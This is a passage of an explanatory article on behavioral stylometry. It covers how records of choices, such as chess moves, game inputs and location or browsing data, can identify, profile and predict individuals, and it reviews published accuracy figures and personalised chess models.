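# Identifying, predicting and influencing people from records of their choices

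## How a record of choices can reveal who made them

Behavioral stylometry identifies people from the decisions they make. The name comes from the study of written style, in which scholars use habits of wording to work out who wrote an unsigned text. Behavioral stylometry applies the same reasoning to chess moves, keystrokes, journeys, web browsing and shopping, which phones, websites and game servers routinely record. A statistical model fitted to such a record can sometimes identify the person who made it among thousands of people, and a related kind of model can predict what that person will do next. Whether anyone can use such a prediction to change what the person does is a separate question with its own evidence.

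Analysts work from a *decision trace*, a record of one person's successive choices and, where available, the situation in which each was made. In chess, the situation is the position on the board and the choice is the move. A browsing log may hold only sites and times, so an analyst has to reconstruct the situation from the sites just visited. Situations matter because a choice is informative only in comparison with its alternatives. An observer can learn something about a player from an odd move in an ordinary position, but nothing from a move that was the only legal one.

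### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

The simplest task is checking whether a person is who they claim to be. Candel (2023), in *The Theoretical Limits of Biometry*, separates this one-to-one check, known as verification, from the harder one-to-many search. A verification system compares a fresh sample of the person's behavior with a stored one and accepts the claim if the two are similar enough. A stricter threshold for similarity keeps out more impostors but also rejects more genuine users. The *equal error rate* is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected.

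Identification means finding a person among many candidates, with no claimed identity to check. The analyst has a *query set*, which is data from an unknown person, and a *candidate pool* of people, each with a *reference set* of data already tied to them. *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced behavioral stylometry as a task for chess, used 100 query games and 100 reference games per player. The usual score is *top-1 accuracy*, the share of query sets for which the first-ranked candidate is the right one (other papers call it P@1, rank-1 rate or correctness). This score means little without the size of the pool. *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale* (Omi, Caccia and colleagues, 2025) reports 94.4% among 47,864 chess players, compared with 0.002% for random guessing.

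Most such tests are *closed-set*, meaning the person is certain to be in the pool. In an *open-set* test, the person may be absent, so the system must be able to return "none of these".

A low equal error rate does not guarantee high top-1 accuracy. A check that wrongly accepts 1% of strangers may be tolerable at a login screen, but it would produce about 479 false matches among 47,863 wrong candidates. *Biometric Performance as a Function of Gallery Size* (2019) found that top-1 accuracy falls as the pool grows, while the equal error rate stays stable.

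Profiling here means inferring a person's traits. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) lists income, gender, age and personality among the things researchers have predicted from location data. Profiling doesn't require a name, since a profile can be attached to a numbered record as easily as to a known customer.

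The remaining task is to predict a person's next action. An *individual behavior model* is fitted to one person's trace and gives the probability of each action they might take next. For board games, the standard score is *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which the move the model rates most likely is the one the person played.

### From predicting a choice to naming the chooser

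Suppose a model supplies p(action | situation, person), the probability that a given person would take a given action in a given situation. Before the event this number is a forecast. Afterwards it is evidence about who acted, and Bayes' rule turns it into a probability for each candidate:

P(person | trace) ∝ P(person) × p(action 1 | situation 1, person) × p(action 2 | situation 2, person) × …

The first factor is the prior, which is the same for every candidate if nothing else is known. An analyst computes the product for each candidate and divides it by the total for all candidates, so that the probabilities add up to one. This is true even when the true author is missing from the pool, so the rule then ranks an innocent candidate first.

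Suppose a record of repeated choices between two options comes from either player A, who picks the first option 60% of the time, or player B, who picks it 50% of the time. Each first-option choice in the record multiplies the odds that the player is A by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each second-option choice multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. If A and B start out equally likely, then after 100 choices, 60 of them for the first option, the odds in favor of A are 1.2⁶⁰ × 0.8⁴⁰, or about 7.5 to 1. After 500 choices in the same proportion, they are about 23,570 to 1. The longer record doesn't make either player's next choice easier to predict, and the best forecast of A's next choice is still wrong 40% of the time.

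In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a separate move-predicting model for each of 400 players, ran all of them on the query games and named the player whose model got the most moves right. This is a coarse version of the rule, because it counts correct predictions and ignores the probability each model gave to the moves. Omi and colleagues instead use one shared network and give each player a *style vector*, a list of numbers (256 for chess) that summarizes how that person makes decisions. The vector tunes the network to play like them. Given games by an unknown player, the procedure, as *Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes it, keeps the shared network fixed and adjusts a new vector until the observed moves are as probable as possible. Omi and colleagues' system then names the player whose stored vector points most nearly in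 the same direction, as measured by cosine similarity.

A model that predicts each person's choices well enough to tell people apart can also identify them, but a system can identify people without being able to predict anything. The 2022 chess system, for example, identifies players by condensing their games into vectors and comparing them, and it cannot produce a move. Good prediction does not guarantee identification either. If everyone would make the same choice, a model can predict it perfectly, but every factor in the product is the same for every candidate, so the product cannot distinguish between them.

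*Behavioral Fingerprinting and Navigation Prediction in Web Browsing* (Elsaghbini, Fahs and colleagues, 2026) describes two models built on the same month of browsing records, one to identify users and one to predict the next site they would visit. The first picked the right user out of 2,140 for 89.8% of sessions, and the second predicted the next site correctly 80.2% of the time. These figures are not comparable, because the identification model also received each user's demographic attributes and was tested on sessions from the same period as its training sessions, while the prediction model had to forecast later sessions from earlier ones. For identification, a "session" was a burst of requests at most two seconds apart, which may be only a single page loading its parts. The paper gives no score for simply guessing the last site again, so it is unclear how much of the 80.2% reflects knowledge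 of the person.

### How many choices it takes

The 2020 chess paper also works out how a small edge in prediction adds up. Let each personal model be right with probability p on other people's moves and p(1 + ε) on its own player's. Among n players, the right model will make the most correct predictions with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of moves m exceeds

m > (24/ε²) × [ln n + ln(1/δ)]

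With 400 players, accuracies of 50% and 55% (so ε is 0.1) and 90% confidence, the bound is just under 20,000 moves. This is a loose guarantee, and in practice 100 games were nearly always enough. Because the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of players, doubling that number adds only about 1,660 moves, whatever the starting size.

That result assumes that the gap ε stays the same however many people join the pool, which makes matching easier. *Asymptotic Limits of Privacy in Bayesian Time Series Matching* (Takbiri, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the gap shrink as the pool grows. If n people differ only in their probability of picking the first of two options, the nearest neighbors on that scale are roughly 1/n apart. A frequency estimated from m choices is off by roughly 1/√m, so m has to grow faster than n² for the matches to become reliable. With r options per choice,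 the requirement drops to n^(2/(r−1)), which for five options is the square root of n. These growth rates describe very large populations and do not give usable counts for a particular one, but they explain why choices among many options identify people so much faster than yes-or-no answers. Both the reference trace and the query trace have to be long enough, because extra length in one does not make up for too little in the other.

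A record of choices can identify a person even if it leaves out the order of the choices. *Where You Are Is Who You Are* (2015) matched people across two datasets using only how often each person did each thing, and this sometimes worked better than more complicated models. Matching everyone at once worked better than matching people one at a time.

All of these calculations depend on two assumptions that real traces only partly satisfy. One is that the choices are independent. Chess players repeat memorized openings, and shoppers reorder last week's basket. If the 500 choices in the example were really 100 decisions, each recorded five times, the correct odds would be 7.5 to 1, not the calculated 23,570 to 1. A model can correct for this by making each probability depend on what the person has just done, if it captures that dependence correctly.

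The other assumption is that people's habits stay the same over time. Habits are stable enough to be useful for identification, but a reference set becomes less useful as it ages. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, identified people in the phone location records of half a million users, and found that accuracy dropped by about 0.93 percentage points for every week added between the two sets of data. *Temporal and cultural limits of privacy in smartphone app usage*, which covers 3.5 million people over a year, reports a similar slow change in the apps people use.

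### Counting in bits

Identifying information can be measured in bits, each of which halves the number of remaining candidates. Singling out one person in a pool of n takes log₂ n bits, which is about 15.5 for 47,864 chess players and about 33 for everyone on Earth. According to a primer by the digital-rights group EFF, a fact provides −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that it is true of a random person. The bits from several facts can be added together only if the facts are independent. A birthday provides 8.51 bits and a star sign 3.58, but the two together still provide only 8.51 because the birthday determines the sign.

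In the example of players A and B, each choice by A yields an average of 0.029 bits in favor of A over B. This average is the relative entropy between the two players' habits, which Candel describes as a general measure of biometric information. Five hundred choices therefore give about 14.5 bits, one bit less than the chess pool requires. If A were hidden among 47,863 players who all behaved like B, the odds of 23,570 to 1 for A over B would translate to a probability of only about one in three that A made the choices. Reaching 95% would take about 680 choices.

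These bit counts are minimums. Ensuring that no two people in a pool look alike takes more bits than picking out one target, as in the birthday problem. By Candel's formula, keeping the chance of any match below 5% among 47,864 people takes about 34 bits, and noise raises the number further because people's behavior varies from one occasion to the next. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, also point out that the "33 bits" rule treats every pattern as equally common. In their model, data with an average of 40 bits could be used to correctly identify anywhere from 45% to 99% of the world's population, depending on how unevenly people are spread over the possible patterns.

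### Why being unique is not yet being identified

Many privacy studies measure *uniqueness*, or unicity, rather than top-1 accuracy. Uniqueness is the share of people in a dataset whom a few known data points single out. For location data, Farzanehfar and colleagues define it as the fraction of trajectories that are unique given p points chosen at random from each. A high value shows that the records differ from one another. To name the person behind a record, someone must also know those points about a named person and have reason to think the matching record belongs to that person, not to someone outside the dataset whose data would also match.

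People have long disputed whether the possibility of a lookalike, someone else who fits the same record, protects people from being identified. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) imagine an insurer that publishes the records of 1,000 of its 100,000 Californian customers without names. An employer finds exactly one record that fits an employee, John Doe. The insurer replies that the record could belong to any of the other 99,000 customers. Some statisticians and companies have argued that releasing only a sample protects people for this reason.

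The insurer's objection is sound in principle, but Rocher and colleagues answer that the doubt can be calculated, and a few more facts can be enough to overcome it. If a combination of attributes has probability p, then a person who has it is unique in a population of n with probability (1 − p)^(n−1). A match can still be right when the person is not unique. If three people share the attributes, for example, it is right one time in three. Rocher and colleagues test their method on William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts whose medical records the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found in 1997 from his ZIP code, birth date and gender. They estimate that those facts had a 58% chance of being unique to Weld and that the match had a 77% chance of being correct. Knowing that he had five children would have raised that to 99.8%.

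In *Health Data in an Open World*, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) tried to identify people in the medical bills of 10% of Australians, which the government had published without names. Teague first searched for herself. The data included 17,310 women born in the same year as her, of whom 59 had children in the same two years as she did, and 23 of those lived in her state. None of the 23 matched her children's exact birth dates, so she was not in the sample. The team then searched for 43 other people, using childbirths, injuries and operations reported in public sources, and seven searches returned a single matching record. A 10% sample should contain only about four of 43 people. The team attributed the excess to chance and to the possibility that some of the seven records belonged to other people.

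## Recognising players from their moves

Chess offers the clearest test of behavioral stylometry because servers publish billions of games and the record of a game consists almost entirely of decisions. When a strong anonymous account appears online, informed observers often guess who owns it from the opening moves. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young and colleagues automated the guess with a method from speaker verification, the task of checking whether a recording is of a particular person's voice. Such systems turn each recording into a vector and learn to give similar vectors to recordings of the same voice. The chess system likewise turns games into vectors and learns to give similar vectors to games by the same player.

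### How the chess system works

For each of the player's moves, the network receives the board before and after the move. Twenty-four 8×8 grids mark where each type of piece stands on the two boards, and ten more hold details such as castling rights. A convolutional network, a type designed for images, condenses the grids into 320 numbers per move.

A transformer, the type of network used in language models, then takes the player's moves from one game, each tagged with its place in the sequence, and produces a vector of 512 numbers for the game. The player's vector is the average of their game vectors, which reduces the effect of any one unusual game. In *Chess Signatures of Play*, Turk and Polson (2026) calculate how much averaging helps for a different set of chess features. If the games are independent, the expected error is at most a constant divided by the square root of the number of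 games, so the maximum expected error for 100 games is a tenth of that for one.

To identify an unknown player, the system averages the vectors of that player's games, does the same for each candidate's reference games, and picks the candidate whose average has the highest cosine similarity to the unknown player's.

The network learns which features of play to encode by minimizing a loss function. Each training step uses 20 games from each of 40 players. Let y be the vector of one game by player j, and let c_k be the average vector of player k's games in that batch. The similarity between the game and player k is

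S_k = w × cos(y, c_k) + b

where w and b are two numbers learned in training. For the game's own player, the average leaves out the game itself, because any game resembles an average that includes it. The loss for the game is

L = −S_j + log(exp S_1 + exp S_2 + … + exp S_40)

The first term pulls the game toward the average of the person who played it. The second pushes it away from the other 39 averages, most strongly from the nearest ones. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the similarities imply for the right player. With w at its starting value of 10, if a game has a cosine of 0.8 to its own player's average and 0.5 to each of the others, that probability is 34%. If the other cosines fall to 0.2, it rises to 91%.

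This formula has no terms for openings, playing strength or style, so the network can use anything that separates players. Interpreting the accuracy figures therefore requires comparisons that show what it used.

### What the accuracy figures show about style

McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained the network on 63.7 million fast games by 16,181 amateurs on the chess server Lichess. The main test had 2,844 candidates, each with at least 10,000 games on the server, and used 100 reference games and 100 query games per player. The 578 players to be identified had contributed no games to the training data, but all were among the candidates.

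The team built a much simpler baseline. It records five consecutive moves by the player in each game, ignoring the position on the board, then averages the records over 100 games and matches players by those averages. In complete games, the five moves come from the opening. The team also ran both systems on games with all moves before move 15 removed.

| Players to identify | Candidates | Moves used | Five-move baseline | Neural network |
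|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very active amateurs | 2,844 | all | 92.9% | 97.9% |
| Very active amateurs | 2,844 | from move 15 | 24.4% | 86.0% |
| All amateurs | 41,184 | from move 15 | 8.5% | 54.0% |
| Elite players | 2,157 | all | 65.1% | 55.4% |
| Elite players | 2,157 | from move 15 | 3.9% | 30.8% |

The study's main result is 98% accuracy in identifying players, but the baseline reaches 93% without any representation of the board. Chess players study a few openings and repeat them for years, so someone's first five moves identify them well but reveal little about how they decide in a new situation.

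The network's 86% accuracy is better evidence of a decision style. By move 15, most games have gone beyond memorised moves, and the baseline's fall from 93% to 24% confirms that repeated moves are no longer enough to identify players. The network's accuracy falls by only 12 percentage points.

Even so, the 86% still reflects some knowledge of openings, because the position at move 15, including the arrangement of pawns, still depends partly on the opening that led to it. When the team plotted elite players' vectors, computed only from move 15 on, players with the same favorite first move tended to lie close together. Splitting one player's games as White into king's pawn and queen's pawn openings gave two average vectors that were typically as far apart as those of two different people.

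In a test reported in the study's supplement, the team trained another network only on moves from the 15th onward and tested it on 232 players. It identified 39% of them, while the main network identified 99% on the same task. McIlroy-Young and colleagues conclude that the main network probably draws on what it learned about openings even when it is given only later moves. Some of the gap may also arise because cutting the first 14 moves leaves less material to train on. The 39% is still about 90 times the rate of random guessing, so later decisions do help identify a player. How much of the 86% comes from those decisions alone is unknown.

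Playing strength is another possible shortcut, since estimating it could narrow 2,844 candidates to a few hundred. To test this, the team restricted the pool to players within the same 100-point band of the chess rating scale, which measures strength. The network identified 92.5% of the 522 players rated 1900 to 1999 from move 15 on, and between 92.6% and 100% in the lower bands, which had fewer players. These results rule out strength as the main explanation, but they don't show that equal strength makes identification easier, because the pools are smaller than the main one.

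The network identified 85.3% of the players in its training data and 86.0% of players it had not trained on, so it had not simply memorized the first group. Its accuracy did depend on learning from many people, and a version trained on only 400 players did much worse on everyone else. On the 400 players from the 2020 chess paper, all of whom were in its training data, the main network reached 95.3% from move 15 on. That paper's method, which used one model per player, reached 55.2%.

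### Where accuracy falls

Accuracy dropped to 73.7% among 9,465 players and to 54.0% among 41,184. The larger pools also included players with as few as 1,000 games. *Mixture of Masters* attributes the drop to these less active players, whose habits may be less settled. The original tests cannot confirm this, because the number of candidates increased at the same time. Within the main pool, players with over 40,000 games were only slightly easier to identify than the rest, which suggests that the number of candidates matters too.

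Elite players were much harder to identify. Using only moves from move 15 on, the network identified 31% of them, and adding 2,844 amateurs to the pool barely changed the figure, so it was confusing elite players with one another. This may be because the best players agree more often on the best move, which leaves less room for personal preference, or because the network had learned only from amateurs. A version trained on 1,813 elite players did even worse, but that is too few players to rule out the second explanation. With complete games, the five-move baseline identified 65% of elite players and the network 55%. Opening repertoires evidently distinguish elite players well, and the amateur-trained network made poor use of them.

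*Mixture of Masters* later tested a new network, which identifies players from images of the board, on ten of the world's best grandmasters. The right grandmaster was among the three nearest matches 68% of the time, compared with 30% by chance, and among the five nearest 80% of the time, compared with 50%. The paper also describes a separate move-predicting model for each grandmaster. When the players were ranked by the probability a model gave to their games, the model's own player came first in nine cases out of ten. The models' advantage on their own player's moves was greatest in the opening but lasted into the endgame. Elite players therefore seem to have recognizable habits, although detecting them takes large collections of games.

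In the original study, McIlroy-Young and colleagues split each player's games at random, so the reference and query games come from the same years. None of the study's figures therefore show how well the system would recognise someone whose only known games are old.

There has also been little independent replication. McIlroy-Young and colleagues cite ethical concerns about releasing the trained model and full training code, and the *Mixture of Masters* team could not obtain them. August's bachelor's thesis, *A Few-Shot Embedding Learning Approach*, rebuilt the method with clock times added and reports 84% accuracy among 105,110 players. Without the clock times, accuracy was 0.2%, far lower than the original study would suggest, and August could not explain why. Blanking out only the opponent's remaining time cut accuracy from 84% to 21%, which is odd because the player does not directly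 choose it. The clock readings may have revealed each player's preferred time limit. Until someone resolves this, the 84% is weak evidence about playing style.

### Other games and the role of hand movements

Video games record more than players' decisions. A replay can show how a player moved the mouse, how quickly they corrected their aim and which keys they pressed, so a system can identify them by these motor habits, using little information about their strategy.

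The early studies mixed the two. Work on the strategy game StarCraft 2 relied mainly on the order in which players built things. *Automatic Player Identification in Dota 2* (Yuen, Thomson and Don, 2020) studied a team game in which each person controls one hero. It combined mouse movements with match statistics and the items players bought, including where they kept those items, which is a clue to their keyboard settings. Using 356 matches by 93 people, all playing the same hero, the system could tell with 95% accuracy whether two matches had the same player. Because this test compares only two matches at a time, its score is not comparable with the chess figures. The best results required all three kinds of data.

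*Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (Zhang, 2026) tests whether a model can tell if the same person played two matches of the shooter Counter-Strike 2. The matches came from 130 professionals and from 107 amateurs who confirmed that they had played them personally. The model compares two matches on 245 measures, from crosshair corrections to spending on weapons, and on a summary of the action sequences around each fight. It was tested only on people who were not in the training data. Zhang evaluates it by AUC, the probability that it scores a random pair of matches by the same person higher than a random pair by different people. Guessing would give 0.5. The model reached 0.926 for amateurs and 0.956 for professionals.

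Match results such as kills and damage gave only 0.572 for amateurs. Zhang then removed groups of measures to see which mattered. In the amateur test, aiming, movement and shooting mechanics alone gave 0.915, against 0.916 for all 245 measures. Without them, the score fell to 0.738. Removing the tactical measures, such as buying habits and early risk-taking, lowered the score by just 0.002. Timing, positioning and tactics therefore carry some information about identity, since 0.738 is well above guessing, but they add almost nothing once the mechanics are known.

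*PlayerEmbed* (Schneider, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses raw input instead of hand-picked measures. The input comes from DDraceNetwork, a free platform game in which players swing through obstacle courses on a grappling hook. The server records the movement and jump keys, the mouse buttons and the cursor position 50 times a second, and the researchers add the character's speed. A network turns each 20-second clip into 128 numbers, which the system compares with each player's average, much as in the chess study.

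Among 1,000 players from the training data, the system identified 79% from one clip and 95% from six clips (two minutes of play). For another 1,000 players who were not in the training data, the figures were 62% and 88%, with all 2,000 people as candidates. The researchers never divided a play session between the reference and query data, so the system could not succeed by matching two halves of the same session. The best conventional classifier, which used 151 hand-designed statistics, identified 39% of the 1,000 training players from two minutes of play.

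As in chess, training on more people made the system better at identifying players it hadn't trained on. From two minutes of input, it identified 64% of these players after training on 100 people and 88% after training on 1,000, even though the larger training group also added 900 candidates to the pool.

Some of what the network detects comes from players' software. Four small groups of 20 to 30 players stood apart from everyone else. Schneider and colleagues examined their play and found that two groups used unusual game settings, while the other two showed signs of cheating software, such as a cursor that snapped to its targets. A player's vector can therefore reflect their setup as well as their habits, and a new mouse or a changed setting might alter it.

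Two minutes of raw input can thus identify a player about as well as 100 chess games, but this mostly shows that people handle a mouse and keyboard in recognizable ways. Chess is stronger evidence that choices themselves identify people, because the record of moves doesn't include how the player physically made them.

### Detecting shared and duplicate accounts

Game companies could use such systems to detect banned players who return on new accounts, strong players who use fresh accounts to face beginners (smurfing), and players who pay someone better to raise their rank (boosting). Yuen and colleagues point out that the usual countermeasures are weak. A new account may require only a new email address, blocking an internet address can shut out innocent people who share it, and the owner of a banned computer can sell it. They also describe a student tournament with a $30,000 prize in which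 officials caught a cheater only after a tip-off.

Checking for a substitute player is the easier problem, because the account's own history serves as the reference set. In Zhang's amateur data, AUC rose from 0.923 with one earlier match to 0.982 with ten. For single pairs of matches, AUC fell from 0.985 when both were played on the same day to 0.885 when they were one to three months apart. The history may also include other people's matches if the owner has lent out the account before. Replacing three of five earlier matches with someone else's lowered AUC from 0.975 to 0.894.

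A check with a high AUC can still produce many false accusations when cheating is rare. Suppose that someone other than the owner plays 1 in 200 matches, and that a check catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, which is consistent with an AUC of about 0.98. The check would flag 450 matches correctly and 4,975 wrongly out of 100,000. Zhang therefore proposes using the scores only to decide which cases people should review first, with a right of appeal, and warns that new hardware or an unusual style could make an honest player look suspicious. The study did not test players who disguise their habits.

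Repeated checks also raise the risk of a false alarm, since an honest player tested after every match will eventually fail by bad luck. Turk and Polson propose a running score for chess that limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. They designed it mainly to detect help from a chess engine and tested it only on simulated games.

Finding a banned player behind a new account is harder. The system has to compare the account with every banned player's record, and usually none of them match. The chess and DDraceNetwork tests do not measure this open-set task, because in both the right player was always among the candidates. A new account also starts with no history, so it matters how much play the system needs before it can identify someone. Two minutes of mouse and keyboard input is available almost at once, while 100 chess games may take weeks to play.

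These studies tested their methods on collected data, and none describes a company using them to enforce its rules. The same methods would also work on players who have done nothing wrong. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that committed chess players often keep several accounts, sometimes to try out ideas in private. Linking those accounts could reveal what a player is preparing and when they are online, although using different openings on each account would make them harder to link.

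## Models that choose as a particular person would

To predict a particular player's chess moves, researchers usually adjust a model of the average player, because one person's games are too few to train a network from scratch.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, the usual starting point for such models. Maia uses the same kind of network as AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play chess at superhuman strength, but it learns to predict the move a human made instead of the best move. It has nine versions, one for each rating band, each trained on about 12 million games, according to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026). Maia predicts the player's move between 46% and just over 52% of the time, and is most accurate when the version's band is close to the player's rating. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports 57.1%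 for Maia-3, a newer network that also takes into account the previous seven positions. All these models make the same predictions for players with the same rating.

### A separate copy for each player

The 400 personal models in the 2020 chess paper began as copies of Maia. McIlroy-Young and colleagues continued training each copy on 80% of one amateur's games. They let every layer of the network change, since freezing some layers lowered accuracy. Models that started from random weights instead of Maia's did much worse. The choice of rating band for the original Maia made little difference, apparently because the player's own games outweighed it.

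On games held back from training, the personal copies matched 4 to 5 percentage points more moves than the best-fitting version of Maia, not counting each side's first five moves. The advantage lasted into late positions that almost never appeared in the training games. The copies were also better at predicting mistakes. When the team tried to identify players only from their blunders, about 35% of their moves, accuracy was 98.9%, compared with 98.3% for all moves. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that mistakes are the most revealing moves. The difference is only two or three players out of 400, but the accuracy from blunders alone shows that people blunder in recognizable ways.

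The method needs a very large number of games from each person:

| Games by the player | Closest version of Maia | Personal copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% |
| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% |

The copy trained on 1,000 games did worse than the model it came from, probably because it memorized those games instead of learning the player's habits. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 5,000 games take about 1,000 hours to play, and that fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Identifying an unknown player with separate copies is also slow, because an analyst has to run the player's games through every copy.

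### One network and a style vector per player

Omi and colleagues' style vectors tune the shared network through small additions called *adapters*. In an ordinary layer of a network, a table of weights W₀ turns the input x into the output W₀x. An adapter leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction to it:

output = (W₀ + ABᵀ) x

A and B are narrow tables, here with 16 columns each, so the correction takes fewer numbers than a full table would. Each adapted layer of the chess network has 32 adapters that all players share. A player's own adapter is a blend of them:

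A(player) = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₃₂A₃₂

The system blends B with the same weights. These come from the player's style vector, are positive and add up to one. The system also cuts each table into eight slices and blends each slice separately, so the vector has 32 × 8 = 256 numbers. Omi and colleagues describe the shared adapters as latent skills that players combine in different proportions.

The team first trained a base network on everyone's games, then froze it and trained the adapters and style vectors together. With 47,864 players, this second stage took about 13 seconds of processor time per player, compared with 20 minutes for a separate copy. Its accuracy was within about one percentage point of the copies'. To add a new player, the team froze the adapters too and fitted only the 256 numbers in that player's style vector, which required about 100 games.

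The system identified players it had seen in training with 94.4% accuracy among 47,864 people, and players it had not seen with 87.6% accuracy in a pool of 10,000. For the unseen players, it used adapters trained on only 400 people, which may partly explain the lower accuracy. Still, the skills learned from those 400 were enough to tell thousands of other players apart. Both tests used whole games, so repeated openings probably account for part of the accuracy.

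The method also works in Rocket League, a video game in which cars play soccer. The network receives the positions and speeds of the ball and both cars, and predicts eight controls, such as steering and throttle, ten times a second. Omi and colleagues fitted a vector to each of 2,000 players, with 100 five-minute games per player. They then tried to pick out 1,000 of these players from among all 2,000, and identified 86.7% correctly. Each action is a momentary setting of the controls, so the vectors probably capture motor habits as well as decisions, as in the mouse-and-keyboard studies. Unlike Schneider and colleagues' network, this one can also generate play.

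Style vectors raised average prediction accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0% in chess and from 53.1% to 56.1% in Rocket League, where a prediction counts as correct only if all eight controls match. These gains are much smaller than the differences in how predictable players are. Accuracy for individual players ranged from 45% to 69% in chess and from 44% to 72% in Rocket League.

The vectors seem to describe something stable. When the team split a player's games into batches, the vectors for those batches were far more alike than the vectors of different players. But this doesn't make a style vector a personality profile. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* points out that a personal chess model can predict someone's moves better without its vector matching any named trait.

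### Starting from similar players

Most people have played far fewer than 100 recorded games. Tang and colleagues' system, Maia4All, works with about 20 by starting from players it has already been trained on. It builds on Maia-2, a single network that stores one vector for each of 11 rating groups. The team first replaced those with 1,100 personal vectors, one for each of the 100 most active players in every group, and trained the whole network on these *prototype players*. This made the network more sensitive to differences between individuals.

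A second network then finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar to a new player's. The weighted average of these prototypes' vectors becomes the new player's starting vector, and the system adjusts only this vector to fit the player's games.

Tang and colleagues tested the system on 110 new players. Given 20 games from each player, it reached 53.22% accuracy, compared with 51.46% for Maia-2. The borrowed average alone reached only 51.67%, so most of the improvement came from fitting the vector to the player's own games. Starting the fit from the borrowed average still helped, since starting from the player's rating group gave 52.49%. Without the prototype training, accuracy was 51.89%.

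Tang and colleagues call this 250 times as data-efficient as separate copies, which needed 5,000 games for a similar gain. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different players and base models. More games added little, as accuracy was still only 53.65% with 500 games per player. Maia4All therefore makes a modest gain from personalization possible for ordinary players, but doesn't match the larger gains that separate copies got from tens of thousands of games.

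The network that compares players can also identify them. Given about 20 games, it picked the right prototype player out of 1,100 with 89% accuracy. It had been trained on these players, so the figure does not show how well it would recognize others.

### Why a small gain in prediction is enough to identify someone

In all these systems, knowing who the person is improves prediction by only a few percentage points, but identification is highly accurate. The table also includes the ten grandmaster models from *Mixture of Masters*, whose average accuracy rose from 46.3% to 48.3% after training on each player's games.

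| System | Gain in prediction | Players identified | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies, chess | 4 to 5 points | 98% | 400 |
| Style vectors, chess | 4.6 points | 94.4% | 47,864 |
| Style vectors, Rocket League | 3.0 points | 86.7% | 2,000 |
| Maia4All, chess | 1.8 points | 89% | 1,100 |
| Grandmaster models, chess | 2.0 points | 9 of 10 | 10 |

As with players A and B, a small edge adds up over many choices. In a game where each player makes 40 moves, a gain of 4.6 points means about two more correct predictions, and the personal model still gets about 16 moves wrong. Over 100 games, that is about 184 extra correct predictions out of 4,000. If the moves were independent, chance would typically shift the total by about 31. An advantage almost six times that size is unlikely to come from luck, even with tens of thousands of candidates. Omi and colleagues compare vectors instead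 of counting correct predictions, but their method also relies on evidence accumulated over many choices. The remaining errors probably involve players with very similar habits, whose models predict each other's moves better than an average model would.

High identification accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a model can predict a person's choices. The chess system that identifies the right player 94.4% of the time predicts that player's next move 59% of the time, while a model with no information about the player predicts it 54.4% of the time. Better models may predict more moves, but not all of them, because the same player does not always make the same choice in the same position, as Tang and colleagues point out.

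For the strongest players, knowing who is moving adds even less. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) gave Maia-3 a chess engine's evaluation of each likely move and then added a style vector for each player. The test games were later than those in the training data, and the players were rated above 3000. In their blitz games, the engine's evaluations raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1%, and the style vectors added another 0.2 points. These players' moves seem to depend mostly on what they can calculate in the position, which a strong engine can calculate too.

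### Changing one trait of a player's style

Researchers can add and subtract style vectors because the vectors all describe players in the same terms. Omi and colleagues do this in *style steering*, which changes one trait of a simulated player and leaves the rest of the style mostly intact.

They start with a trait that the chess engine Stockfish can score, such as danger to the king or good use of a pair of bishops. They run each player's model on a fixed set of positions and measure how much its chosen moves change the score. Players more than two standard deviations above average form the high-trait group. The steering direction is then a subtraction:

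direction = average vector of the high-trait group − average vector of all players

Adding this direction to anyone's style vector should give a model that plays like that person but with more of the trait. The team tested this on 2,000 randomly selected players for each of the two traits. The chosen trait increased each time, and the others changed modestly.

Blending two players' vectors works in a similar way. The team took 100 pairs of a weaker and a stronger player and moved the weaker player's vector toward the stronger one's in small steps. At each step, the blended model played 1,000 games against the stronger player's model. Its win rate rose roughly in proportion to the share of the stronger player's vector, until the two models were about even.

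These results show that style vectors capture traits people can recognize, not just arbitrary marks of identity. The evidence is limited, though, because the team used Stockfish's scores both to choose the high-trait players and to judge the outcome. They did not ask human players whether a steered model still felt like the original person.

Steering changes the model and has no effect on the person it imitates. Omi and colleagues suggest using steering to help people improve, for example by showing them a stronger version of their own style. McIlroy-Young and colleagues note that someone could also use a personal model to prepare for a particular opponent.

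### Whether matching moves captures style

Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, argue that move-matching accuracy is a poor measure of style because it penalizes natural variety. Suppose a player in some position chooses one move 60% of the time and another 40%. A model that always picks the first move will match 60% of the player's choices. A model that picks each move as often as the player does will match only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²), although it is the better imitation.

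One solution is to score the probability a model gave to the move actually played, since in the long run no model can beat the true 60/40 split on that measure. Sogliuzzo and colleagues instead compare overall patterns of play. They describe each move by the board before and after it, compress that description to a point on a two-dimensional map and divide the map into a 15×15 grid. If P is the share of the player's moves in each cell and Q is the model's share, the distance between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

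JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M)

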